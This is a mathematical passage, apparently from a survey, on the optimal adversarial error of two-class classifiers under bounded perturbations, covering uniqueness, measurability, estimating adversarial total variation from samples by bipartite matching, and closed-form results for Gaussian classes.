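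This works because randomness does not help against a hard budget when there are two classes. One can run the randomised classifier by drawing t uniformly and applying the corresponding deterministic rule. Whatever t is, the attacker's best move is towards the highest value of f within reach for a class 0 sample, and towards the lowest for a class 1 sample. The adversarial error of the randomised classifier is therefore the average of the deterministic rules' adversarial errors, so at least one deterministic rule does no worse than the randomised classifier.

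### When the optimal classifier is unique

Without an attacker, the best classifier is unique if the positions where both classes are equally likely have total probability zero. Here, two regions count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. This convention fails under attack because two such regions can have different adversarial errors. For example, adding the single point 0.5 to the region above 0.9 does not change the ordinary error on the two intervals. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move every class 0 point between 0.4 and 0.6 onto the added point, which raises the adversarial error from 0.2 to 0.3.

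Frank therefore defines uniqueness differently. Two optimal regions are "equivalent up to degeneracy" if every Borel set that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense. When the classes have densities and ε is positive, this holds exactly when all optimal regions lose the same share of class 0 under attack.

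The intervals fail this test, because the optimal thresholds between 0.7 and 1.1 at a budget of 0.1 misclassify different shares of class 0 under attack. Frank also gives an example in which the best classifier is unique without an attack, but the optimal robust classifier is not unique at any positive budget. Samples are uniform on [−1, 1], and a sample belongs to class 1 with probability 1/4 if it is below 0 and 3/4 if it is above. For budgets up to 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε has the same adversarial error, 1/4 + 3ε/4.

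At a budget of 0.2, these thresholds all have an adversarial error of 0.4, but they are not equally accurate on unaltered data. There, the threshold at 0 has an error of 0.25, and the thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 have an error of 0.3. Someone who picks an optimal robust classifier without checking its error on unaltered data may lose accuracy and gain no robustness.

Another of Frank's examples has a region where the answer makes no difference under attack. One sample in ten belongs to class 0 and lies in [−1/4, 1/4], and class 1 is spread evenly over the rest of [−1, 1]. At a budget of 0.15, it is optimal to answer "1" everywhere and misclassify all of class 0. Answering "0" between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally robust, because the attacker can move every class 0 sample out of that interval but cannot move any class 1 sample into it. Without an attack, answering "0" there reduces the error from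 0.1 to 0.06. The formula printed in the paper gives a reduction of 0.16, which is impossible because class 0 makes up only a tenth of the samples.

On a line, such regions are the only irregularity an optimal classifier can have when the classes have densities. Frank proves that every optimal region is equivalent to one in which all the intervals labelled "1" and all the intervals labelled "0" are longer than 2ε. The boundaries also satisfy a simple equation. Suppose the answer changes from "0" to "1" at a. Moving a slightly to the right saves class 0 points near a − ε and loses class 1 points near a + ε. At an optimum these effects balance, so with equally likely classes and continuous densities p and q,

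p(a − ε) = q(a + ε).

At ε = 0, this is the usual condition that the two densities are equal at the boundary. One can find an optimal classifier by solving the equation, listing the regions its solutions allow, and comparing their adversarial errors.

Uniqueness matters for training because practical methods minimise a smooth substitute for the error. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, when the classes have densities, driving a convex substitute to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the adversarial error to its minimum if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The paper describes when uniqueness holds in general as an open question. Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds how fast the adversarial error falls as the substitute falls, and this bound is informative under the same uniqueness condition.

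A strictly convex loss does not make the optimal classifier unique in the ordinary sense. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that under a hard budget, the classifier's outputs at points farther than ε from all the data do not affect the loss, so they can be anything.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves a bound, in terms of ε, on how far optimal robust classifiers can be from the best ordinary classifier. The bound holds if the densities are non-degenerate, a condition that makes the best ordinary classifier unique. If the boundary of the ordinary classifier is smooth enough, every optimal robust boundary lies locally within a distance proportional to ε of it. The intervals do not meet the non-degeneracy condition because both classes have the same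 density between 0.8 and 1.

### Expansions without a probability

The formula for adversarial error uses the probability of an expanded set, and some expansions of Borel sets are not Borel. Pydi and Jog construct an example in three dimensions. This cannot happen on a line, because any expansion by a positive ε is a union of intervals of length 2ε, and such unions are always Borel.

The construction starts with a Borel set S in a square of side 2ε whose projection onto one side is not Borel. Such sets exist by a classical result. The square is then bent into half a cylinder of radius ε. Each point of the bent set is exactly ε from the point at the same position along the cylinder's axis, and more than ε from every other point of the axis. Expanding the bent set by ε therefore covers exactly the part of the axis that corresponds to the projection of S. If the expansion were Borel, the projection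 would be too, so the expansion is not Borel.

Using a larger family of sets fixes this. Every expansion of a Borel set is an analytic set (a continuous image of a Borel set). Analytic sets are universally measurable, meaning that every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends to them in exactly one way. The adversarial error of any Borel region is therefore well defined.

Pydi and Jog offer a second repair for vector spaces that allows all Lebesgue measurable regions, the sets that have a well-defined volume. They show that the points at a distance of exactly ε from a set have zero volume, so the set's expansion is Lebesgue measurable. This is enough when both classes have densities, but they state the result for all distributions, and it fails for some without densities. Let N be a subset of [0, 1] without a well-defined length, and let A be the set of points (x, ε) in the plane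 with x in N. A has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable. Its expansion by ε contains (x, 0) exactly when x is in N. If class 0 is uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the expansion's probability under class 0 is undefined. The example also contradicts a remark by García Trillos and colleagues that the Lebesgue measurable and universally measurable sets coincide in vector spaces. Restricting the classifier to Borel regions avoids the problem, and their existence theorem shows that this restriction does not raise the optimal error.

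Another way around the problem is to let the attacker move samples by strictly less than ε. For each class, the samples that the attacker can get misclassified then form a union of open balls, which is open and therefore Borel. This changes the optimal error only in special cases. For example, if each distribution is a single point and the two points are exactly 2ε apart, the attacker cannot bring them together, so the optimal error is 0 instead of the 1/2 it would be with closed balls.

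García Trillos and colleagues prove that the open-ball and closed-ball versions have the same optimal error for all but countably many budgets. At budget ε, the closed-ball error is at least the open-ball error, and it is at most the open-ball error at any larger budget. The two can therefore differ only where the open-ball error jumps, and an increasing function has at most countably many jumps. For the two single points, the error jumps once, when the budget is half the distance between them. For the two overlapping intervals, the error rises continuously, so the versions agree at every budget.

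A third option counts a sample as lost if its distance to the region is at most ε, even when no point of the region is within ε of it. If A consists of the points strictly between 0 and 1, a class 0 sample at −ε counts as lost although every point of A is more than ε away. Pydi and Jog note that this version is always well defined but lets the attacker slightly exceed the budget. When the classes have densities, it gives the same error as the original formula.

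### Limits on the average distance

All these results limit how far the attacker can move each sample. Many papers on robust optimisation limit the average distance instead, which replaces the W∞ balls with W₁ balls. The attacker can then move some samples farther by moving others less.

The difference is large when class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 is always at 0. With a hard limit of 0.3 per sample, the curve of TV_r derived earlier gives TV_{0.6} = 0.4 and an error of 0.3. Pairs more than 0.6 apart cannot meet, even if other pairs need to move less than the limit allows. With an average limit of 0.3 for each class, the attacker can move each class 0 point x to x/2 and spread class 1 evenly over [0, 1/2]. Each class moves an average distance of 0.25, and the two become identical, so every classifier has an error of 0.5.

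For smaller budgets, the attacker should match class 1 with the nearest class 0 points. Matching a share m means bringing the class 0 points in [0, m] together with a share m of class 1. If they meet halfway, the average distance in each class is m²/4, so the attacker can afford m = 2√ε. No attack does better, because the class 0 points that meet class 1 have distances from 0 that contribute at least m²/2 to the average, and the two budgets together cover 2ε. The error on the attacked data is then √ε, compared with ε under a hard limit. For a limit on W_p the same argument gives

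½ [(p + 1)(2ε)^p]^{1/(p+1)},

up to a maximum of 1/2. As p grows, this approaches the hard-limit error ε.

| Budget ε | Hard limit (W∞) | Limit on W₂ | Limit on W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the table, the attacker commits first. Under an average limit, the order of play matters if the classifier cannot randomise. Take a W₁ budget of 0.01, for which the table gives an error of 0.1. Suppose a deterministic classifier commits first and answers "1" within a distance t of 0. The attacker can push a share 0.01/t of class 1 out of this region. The classifier already misclassifies the share t of class 0 that lies inside the region, and the attacker can pull in another √0.02 ≈ 0.14 from just outside. The sum of these three shares is smallest at t = 0.1,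 where the error is about 0.17. Other regions do no better, since with any region that contains everything within t of 0, at least as much of class 0 is misclassified.

A randomised classifier can close the gap. It answers "1" with probability 1 at 0, and this probability falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 0.2. An attack with an average distance of 0.01 can change the average probability of answering "1" by at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The error is therefore at most 0.05 on class 1 and at most 0.15 on class 0, because the classifier already answers "1" for a tenth of class 0 without an attack. The average error across the two classes is 0.1, the same as when the attacker commits first.

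Pydi and Jog mention an earlier proof that no equilibrium exists when a penalty on the attacker replaces the hard budget. García Trillos and colleagues prove that one does exist when attackers are penalised for how far they move samples on average, but they allow the classifier to randomise. Randomising helps because the attacker has to choose which samples are worth moving, and that choice depends on where the boundary is.

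## Computing the distance from samples

People usually have labelled examples from each class and rarely know the two distributions themselves. Pairing up these examples gives the exact adversarial total variation between the two samples, but it is much harder to tell how close this number is to TV_r for the underlying distributions.

### The perturbed variation

*The Perturbed Variation* (Harel and Mannor, 2012) proposed TV_r as a way to compare two samples, without any attacker or classifier. Standard two-sample tests check whether two samples come from the same distribution, and with enough data they reject equality even if the difference is tiny. Harel and Mannor wanted to test whether two distributions are similar, with the user deciding how much variation is harmless. For example, recordings of two men of similar build walking should count as similar.

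One experiment used the perturbed variation to rank clips by similarity, searching a collection of 1,083 television commercials for altered copies of 20 clips. Its mean average precision was 0.758, where 1 means that all similar clips come first. A nearest-neighbour score reached 0.741, and two other standard measures reached 0.689 and 0.563.

In a second test, phones recorded the walks of ten women and ten men, and the task was to rank recordings of the same sex first. The perturbed variation scored 0.792, compared with 0.736 for the best alternative. It did best on the women (0.844) but worst of the four measures on the men (0.679). Harel and Mannor suggest that the men varied more in height and weight, which is plausible but hard to check with ten men.

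### Matching two samples

Take n points from each class and give each point a weight of 1/n. Link a class 0 point to a class 1 point if they are at most r apart. A matching is a set of linked pairs in which no point appears twice. If the largest matching has M pairs, then

TV_r = 1 − M/n.

If we keep these M pairs and pair the remaining points arbitrarily, we get a coupling with a mismatch of 1 − M/n. No coupling has a smaller mismatch. If we multiply the table of any coupling by n, every row and column sums to 1, so by Birkhoff's theorem the table is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings. Each of these pairings has at most M pairs within r, so the coupling puts at most M/n of its probability on pairs within r.

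For example, let class 0 have points at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class 1 at 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 9. The attacker can move each point by up to 0.5, so r = 1.

| Class 0 point | Class 1 points within 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.5, 3 |
| 6 | none |

The largest matching joins 1 to 1.5 and 2 to 2.5, so M = 2 and TV_r = 1/2. The optimal adversarial error is therefore (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

The order of pairing matters. If we pair 2 with 1.5 first, the point at 1 has no partner left, so we get only one pair. This matching is maximal, because we cannot add another pair to it, but it is not maximum, because a different matching has more pairs. Using the one-pair matching would give TV_r = 3/4 and an error of only 1/8. Dohmatob describes the algorithm as "maximal matching", but the formula requires a maximum matching.

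We can enlarge the matching from one pair to two by following the chain 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5. Only the middle link is in the matching, so replacing it with the two outer links gains a pair. Such a chain is called an augmenting path, and a matching is maximum exactly when no augmenting path exists.

When the points lie on a line, sorting them removes the need to search for paths. The algorithm repeatedly compares the lowest remaining point of each class. If the two are within r of each other, it pairs them. Otherwise it discards the lower one, which is too far from every remaining point of the other class. In the example, it discards 0, pairs 1 with 1.5 and 2 with 2.5, and then discards 3 and 6.

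### König's theorem and the best classifier

A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. The points that a classifier loses under attack always form a vertex cover, because two linked points can be moved to the same place, where the classifier must get one of them wrong. Conversely, if we remove the points in a vertex cover, the remaining points of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart, so their ε-balls do not overlap and a classifier can label every remaining ball correctly. The fewest points any classifier can lose is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

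By König's theorem, when links run only between two groups, the smallest vertex cover has as many points as the largest matching. It cannot have fewer, because each matched pair needs its own point in the cover. The alternating search used earlier to construct a classifier finds a cover of this size, made up of the class 0 points that the search does not reach and the class 1 points that it does.

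In the example, the search starts from the unmatched points 0 and 6. They have no links, so the search ends immediately and the cover is {1, 2}. The corresponding classifier outputs "0" within 0.5 of 0 or 6 and "1" everywhere else. It misclassifies the class 0 points at 1 and 2 but classifies the other six points correctly under any attack, so its error is 2/8 = 1/4.

The set {2, 1.5} is also a minimum cover. The classifier based on it outputs "0" from −0.5 to 1.5 and from 5.5 to 6.5, and loses one point of each class. *Mapping Matchings to Minimum Vertex Covers* (2020) proves that König's procedure can find every minimum cover if it can also start from smaller matchings. Here, it finds {2, 1.5} when it starts from the single pair 2 and 2.5.

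Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, delete the smallest cover from the training data and train a classifier such as nearest neighbours, a decision tree or a random forest on the rest. They call this defence adversarial pruning and report that it consistently improves robustness. Finding the smallest cover requires only a maximum matching for two classes but is NP-hard for three or more.

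After pruning, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest retained point has the optimal adversarial error on the original sample. A retained point that moves by at most ε is still more than ε from every retained point of the other class, so its nearest retained point has the correct label. This guarantee covers only the sample, because new data may contain points unlike any in it.

### Weighted samples and running time

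If the points have unequal weights, a linear program replaces the matching. Let class 0 point xᵢ have weight pᵢ and class 1 point yⱼ have weight qⱼ, with each set of weights adding up to 1. Let Zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the probability placed on the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ), with Zᵢⱼ = 0 if the two points are more than r apart. Then

TV_r = 1 − maximum of Σᵢⱼ Zᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢ for every i and Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ ≤ qⱼ for every j.

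Suppose the class 0 points at 0, 1, 2 and 6 have weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the class 1 points keep 0.25 each. We can match the 0.2 at point 1 to 1.5. From the weight at point 2, we can match 0.05 to 1.5 and 0.25 each to 2.5 and 3. The matched weight totals 0.75, so TV_r = 0.25 and the optimal error is 0.375. The minimum-weight cover is now {1.5, 2.5, 3}, with a weight of 0.75, so the best classifier errs on three class 1 points instead of two class 0 points.

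Harel and Mannor write the program in terms of the unmatched weight and minimise half of its sum over both classes. Dohmatob leaves out the half. His weights also add up to 1 in each class, so his program returns twice the correct value.

Harel and Mannor also make a mistake when the samples have different sizes n and m. They match whole points and return ½[(1 − M/n) + (1 − M/m)], where M is the number of matched pairs. Dohmatob's algorithm uses the same formula. If one sample has 1,000 points and the other 2,000, all at the same position, the formula gives 1/4, although the two distributions are identical. The linear program with weights 1/n and 1/m gives the correct value of 0.

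For two samples of n points each, computing the pairwise distances takes about n² steps. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm then finds a maximum matching in time at most proportional to E√n, where E is the number of links. In their work on image datasets, Bhagoji and colleagues use a solver for general assignment problems instead. This gives the same answer, but Harel and Mannor point out that the classical method for such problems takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. With 2,000 points per class (4,000 in total) and ten links per point, the cube of the total is 64 billion, while E times the square root of the total is about 1.3 million.

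For very large samples, one can stop Hopcroft–Karp early. *Fully Dynamic Geometric Vertex Cover and Matching* (2024) explains that if no augmenting path with 2ℓ + 1 or fewer links remains, the current matching has at least (ℓ + 1)/(ℓ + 2) of the maximum number of pairs. This fraction is 1/2 for ℓ = 0, which covers any maximal matching, and 10/11 for ℓ = 9. An unfinished matching still gives a lower bound on the sample's optimal error, because every matching extends to a coupling.

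### Why the sample value is too high on average

The sample value of TV_r overestimates the true value on average because TV_r is convex. If we mix several pairs of distributions in fixed proportions, mixing their best couplings in the same proportions gives a coupling of the mixtures. Its mismatch is the average of the individual values, so TV_r of the mixtures cannot exceed that average.

Now let P̂ and Q̂ be the distributions of two random samples from P and Q. Averaged over all possible samples, P̂ gives P and Q̂ gives Q. Hence

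TV_r(P, Q) ≤ E[TV_r(P̂, Q̂)],

and the implied error limit (1 − TV_r)/2 is too low on average.

For example, suppose each class takes the values 0 and 10 with equal probability, and let r = 1. The classes are identical, so TV_r = 0 and every classifier has an error of 1/2. With one sample point per class, the two points differ half the time, so the sample value of TV_r averages 0.5 and the implied error averages 0.25. With two points per class, the sample value averages 0.375 and the implied error 0.31. With 100, the averages are about 0.06 and 0.47.

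More data never increases the average overestimate. Suppose we drop one random point from each sample of size n. Averaging the resulting empirical distributions over the choice of dropped points gives back those of the full samples, so by convexity the average value at size n is no higher than at size n − 1. Computing TV_r on subsamples of several sizes shows whether the value is still falling as the sample size grows.

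The sample value varies little around its own average. Replacing one point changes M by at most 1 and the value by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to quantities that depend only slightly on each independent observation, then gives

Pr(sample value < its average − t) ≤ exp(−nt²).

Harel and Mannor prove a similar bound with a weaker constant. The journal version also analyses their score when the data contain outliers.

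Together with the direction of the bias, this inequality implies that, in any dimension, the true optimal error is at least the sample's optimal error minus t/2, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nt²). With 2,000 independent points per class and t = 0.05, the margin is 0.025 and the confidence is above 99%. A high optimal error on a sample is therefore good evidence that no robust classifier exists for that budget, but a low one may only mean that the sample is too small.

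### How much data the estimate needs

In high dimensions, the sample limit can be far too low. Let both classes be uniform on the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions. For r below 1, the probability that two random points are within r of each other is at most

exp(−d(1 − r²/2)²/2).

For d = 100 and r = 0.5 this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A million points per class form 10¹² cross-class pairs, so the expected number of pairs within r is about 0.00002, and the sample value is almost certainly 1. The classes are identical, so no classifier can have an error below 1/2, but a sample value of 1 corresponds to a lowest possible error of 0.

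Harel and Mannor use this example to prove that the matching estimate can need a sample size exponential in the dimension. Their printed exponent, d(1 − r²/2)/2, omits the square, which makes the theorem false for r close to 1. Their proof covers only the matching estimate, although Dohmatob concludes from their work that "any other algorithm" will typically have the same problem.

Harel and Mannor also state an upper bound on the estimation error when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose K boxes of side r cover the data. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample value differs from the true value by at most

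√(2[ln(2(2^K − 2)) + ln(1/δ)]/n).

For a fixed δ, this requires n to grow in proportion to K, which is about (1/r)^d for data in a unit cube.

The bound is false as stated. Let class 0 be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and let class 1 be uniform on the same segment shifted by (r, −r). Every class 0 point has a counterpart exactly r away, so TV_r = 0. A class 1 point that differs from that counterpart by t in each coordinate is r + |t| away. Random samples almost never contain exact counterparts, so no pair matches and the sample value is 1 however large n is.

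The proof uses only the number of points in each box, but the points' positions within the boxes also matter. On a line with r = 1, points at 0.9 and 1.1 are within the tolerance of each other and points at 0.1 and 1.9 are not, even though both pairs occupy the same two boxes.

Smaller boxes give a correct bound. Let K boxes of side s cover both classes. On average, the total variation between the box frequencies of a sample and the true box probabilities is at most ½√(K/n). Two points in the same box are at most s apart, so TV_s between a sample and its distribution is also at most ½√(K/n) on average. Applying the relaxed triangle inequality once for each class gives, for 2s ≤ r,

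TV_r(P, Q) ≤ E[TV_r(P̂, Q̂)] ≤ TV_{r−2s}(P, Q) + √(K/n).

A unit square with s = 0.05 has 400 boxes, and the last term is 0.1 with 40,000 points per class. In ten dimensions, keeping that term at 0.1 with the same s requires about 10¹⁵ points per class. The bound also explains the failure on the diagonal segments, where TV_{r−2s} is 1 for every positive s even though TV_r is 0.

*A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions* (2024) finds a similar advantage in leaving some probability unmatched. In the plane, the error of its metric falls roughly as n^(−1/4) in the p = ∞ case, while the ∞-Wasserstein distance estimated from samples does not converge to the true value. With the classes at 0 and 10, for example, turning a sample into the distribution it came from moves some probability the full distance of 10 unless exactly half of the sample is at each position.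 W∞ therefore stays at 10 as n grows, while the unmatched share shrinks.

TV_r is much easier to estimate when the data lie on a line. In Strassen's formula, filling a gap of at most 2r in the set A leaves its expansion unchanged, so we need to consider only sets made of a few well-separated intervals. Harel and Mannor therefore suggest projecting high-dimensional data onto random lines. Projection never increases Euclidean distances, so it cannot increase TV_r. If TV_r is large for some projection, a classifier that uses only that projection is robust. However, the classes may still be far apart in the full space even if TV_r is small for every projection tried.

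Harel and Mannor also propose correcting the bias by bootstrapping, or recomputing the score on random resamples of the data. In simulations with shifted uniform distributions on a line, tests based on this method had error rates below 5% at every sample size. But bootstrapping cannot help in the sphere example. If no cross-class pair in the original sample is within r, no resample contains such a pair either, so every resample gives a value of 1 and the bias can't be detected.

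The newest results replace the hard budget with a smooth penalty. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* considers attackers who incur a penalty such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. It proves that the optimal error on a sample has approximately Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/√n around its own average, provided the dual transport problem has a unique solution. The bias, which is the difference between that average and the true value, remains. A second theorem centres the fluctuations on the true value, but only when both the sample and the underlying distribution are smoothed with random noise.

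The paper calls the hard budget "too singular" for these results because a tiny change in the data can make the optimal error jump, as it does for two single points exactly 2ε apart. It also shows that the optimal error under a hard budget is upper semicontinuous. So as the sample distributions converge to the true ones, the sample errors can stay below the true optimal error, as they do on the diagonal segments, but they cannot converge to a higher value.

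Under a smooth cost, the paper also bounds how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on new data than the best classifier for the true distribution. With n samples in d dimensions, where d is at least three, the bound falls as n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. For data in a bounded region, the bound can use a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension in place of d. If ten-dimensional data lie close to a four-dimensional surface, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data.

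## Exact values for Gaussians

When the class distributions have simple formulas, we can find the optimal adversarial error exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Pydi and Jog do this with a coupling and a classifier. If the coupling pairs a share s of the probability at distances of at most 2ε, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least s/2, so a classifier with exactly that error is optimal. They say the classifier is easy to guess in their examples and the hard part is finding the coupling.

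In this section, Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and Q no longer refers to class 1. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The classes are equally likely, and the attacker can move samples from both unless stated otherwise.

### Equal variances on a line

Let class 0 be N(0, 1) and class 1 be N(2, 1), with a budget ε below 1. We build the coupling by shifting the class 1 density left by 2ε, which centres it at 2 − 2ε. It then crosses the class 0 density at 1 − ε, halfway between the two centres. The area under both curves consists of two tails, each with probability Q(1 − ε). We pair each class 0 point x in this shared area with the class 1 point x + 2ε. This matches a fraction 2Q(1 − ε) of each class, so no classifier has an error below Q(1 − ε).

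A threshold at 1 reaches this bound. The attacker can push a class 0 point over the threshold if it lies above 1 − ε, which has probability Q(1 − ε). By symmetry, the classifier loses the same share of class 1. Hence

optimal adversarial error = Q(1 − ε) for ε ≤ 1.

The optimal error is 0.159 without an attacker, 0.309 at ε = 0.5, and 0.5 at ε = 1, where the attacker can move both centres to 1 and make the classes identical. For larger ε, a classifier can do no better than give the same answer everywhere. Keeping the threshold at 1 would be worse than guessing, with an error of 0.69 at ε = 1.5. If the attacker can move only one class, the optimal error is Q(1 − ε/2), or 0.227 at ε = 0.5.

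The Wasserstein bound is as uninformative here as it was for the two overlapping intervals, because the classes again differ only by a shift. W_p = 2 for every p, so the bound is negative at a budget of 0.5, while the true error is 0.309.

The coupling that minimises the average distance is also a poor guide to the adversarial distance. It pairs points in sorted order, each x with x + 2, so at a budget of 0.5, where the tolerance is 1, it matches nothing. The coupling based on the shared area matches 0.617 of the probability. However, Pydi and Jog prove that for two classes with densities on a line, TV_{2ε} = 0 exactly when all sorted pairs are at most 2ε apart.

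The threshold at 1 also minimizes the clean error, meaning the error without an attacker, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy in this example. Frank proves that, for budgets below 1, this threshold is the only optimal robust classifier, up to degeneracy.

### Many features and any convex attack

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem in any number of dimensions. Class 1 is N(μ, Σ) and class 0 is N(−μ, Σ), where μ is a vector and Σ is the shared covariance matrix. The attacker can add any vector in εB to a sample, where B is a closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin and contains a small ball around it. For example, B could be a Euclidean ball or a box that limits each coordinate separately.

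Let α be the solution of this convex problem:

minimise √(yᵀΣ⁻¹y) over y and z, subject to y + z = μ and z in εB.

The optimal adversarial error is then Q(α).

The vector z is the shift in a translation attack, which moves the centres from μ and −μ to y and −y. The quantity being minimised is the distance from y to the origin, measured in standard deviations. The two shifted Gaussians share a probability of 2Q(α), so no classifier can have an error below Q(α).

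For the other half of the proof, consider a linear classifier that answers "1" when wᵀx > 0. The attacker can reduce wᵀx by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the largest value of wᵀv over all v in B. The adversarial error is therefore

Q((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖\*)/√(wᵀΣw)).

We now choose w = Σ⁻¹y. Since z is the point of εB closest to μ in the distance defined by Σ, z maximizes wᵀv over v in εB. So ε‖w‖\* = wᵀz, and the numerator is wᵀμ − wᵀz = wᵀy = α². The denominator is α, so the error is Q(α), which equals the lower bound.

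If the features are independent with standard deviation σ and B is the Euclidean unit ball, the attacker moves each centre straight towards the origin. Then α = (‖μ‖ − ε)/σ, and the same classifier is optimal for every ε below ‖μ‖. The same happens whenever B is an ellipsoid with the shape of Σ. Bhagoji and colleagues give y = αμ and z = εμ for this case, which is correct only if μ has length 1 in the distance defined by Σ.

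*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the Euclidean result without transport. The proof uses the classical fact that, among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces have the least probable ε-expansion. Given any classifier, it replaces the "0" region with a half-space that has the same probability under class 1, and the "1" region with a half-space, facing the other way, that has the same probability under class 0. Neither replacement makes it easier for the attacker to cause errors.

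The two half-spaces must also cover the whole space, so that every position has a label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on optimal tests, the new "0" region contains at least as much of class 0 as the old one did. The probabilities of the two half-spaces under class 0 therefore sum to at least 1, so they leave no gap. Trimming any overlap gives a linear classifier whose clean and adversarial errors are both no higher than those of the original.

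The proof also shows that linear classifiers achieve the best possible compromises in any trade-off between the two errors. There is no trade-off when the classes are equally likely, because one threshold minimises both errors, but Dobriban and colleagues find one when the classes have unequal frequencies.

They also try to show that nearly optimal robust classifiers on a line must be nearly linear, but their bound compares a classifier's adversarial error with the lowest clean error. For N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) at a budget of 0.5, the lowest clean error is 0.159, but no classifier has an adversarial error below 0.309. The bound therefore barely constrains classifiers close to the true optimum.

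### Weak features and the cost of robustness

A trade-off appears even with equally likely classes if the shape of the attack set does not match the covariance. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The convex problem then splits into one problem per feature. If the coordinates of μ are non-negative, the solution is

zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε) and yᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0).

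Each coordinate of μ shrinks toward zero by ε, or becomes zero if its absolute value is less than ε. The best robust classifier uses the resulting vector y as its weights, so it gives no weight to features that the attacker can erase.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.3. Then y = (0.7, 0), so the best robust classifier uses only the first feature, and its adversarial error is Q(0.7) = 0.242. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses the weights (1, 0.2).

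| Weights | Clean error | Adversarial error at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.155 | 0.246 |
| (1, 0) | 0.159 | 0.242 |

No classifier can have both a clean error of 0.154 and an adversarial error of 0.242, because the classifier with the lowest clean error is essentially unique. Bhagoji and colleagues ask which classifier to deploy in such a case, and the answer depends on how often attacks occur. Of the first and last classifiers in the table, the one with weights (1, 0.2) makes fewer errors overall if the attacker tampers with less than about 31% of samples.

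The differences are small here because there is only one weak feature. With many weak features they become large. Keep the strong feature with mean 1, and add a number of independent weak features with mean 0.2 each:

| Weak features | Lowest clean error | Adversarial error of the same classifier at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| 25 | 0.079 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.720 |

In every row, the classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 0.159 and an adversarial error of 0.242. A hundred weak features together identify the class almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse which class each one favors. Bhagoji and colleagues call such features "non-robust". They exist because the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, while the classifier benefits from adding up evidence across features.

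The first small increases in the budget raise the optimal adversarial error the most. With 100 weak features, the error rises from 0.013 at ε = 0 to 0.089 at ε = 0.1 and 0.212 at ε = 0.2. By then the attacker has erased all the weak features, and increasing ε to 0.3 raises the error only to 0.242.

When features are correlated, the best attack may widen the gap between the class means in some of them. Take μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.3 as before, but let the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The solution is now y = (0.7, 0.5). The attacker lowers the first feature of class 1 samples and raises the second, even though the second feature's mean is already higher in class 1 than in class 0. Two features with a strong positive correlation usually rise and fall together, so a classifier can learn a lot from the difference between them, and the attack makes that difference smaller.

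The robust classifier weights the features 5 to −1 and has a clean error of 0.129 and an adversarial error of 0.240. Without an attacker, the best weighting is 7 to −5, which lowers the clean error to 0.079 but raises the adversarial error to 0.286.

### Equal means and unequal variances

Two Gaussians with the same mean differ only in their spread, so a single threshold is not enough. Let class 0 be N(0, 1) and class 1 be N(0, 4). The best classifier answers "0" between −m and m and "1" outside. At the boundary, the class 0 density at m − ε must equal the class 1 density at m + ε, as in the boundary equation for densities on a line. Taking logarithms gives

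(m − ε)²/2 = ln 2 + (m + ε)²/8,

and the larger solution of this quadratic equation is

m = [5ε + 4√(ε² + 1.5 ln 2)]/3.

The attacker can cause an error on class 0 points farther than m − ε from the centre and on class 1 points closer than m + ε. The optimal adversarial error is therefore

Q(m − ε) + ½ − Q((m + ε)/2).

| Budget ε | Boundary m | Optimal adversarial error | Clean error of the same classifier | Adversarial error with the boundary left at 1.36 |
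|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.741 |

The optimal error approaches 1/2 as the budget grows but never reaches it. Sorted pairing matches each class 0 point x with 2x, and these pairs can be arbitrarily far apart, so TV_{2ε} is positive at every budget. Frank gives a general formula for the boundary, which agrees with the one above. He also proves that the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every budget.

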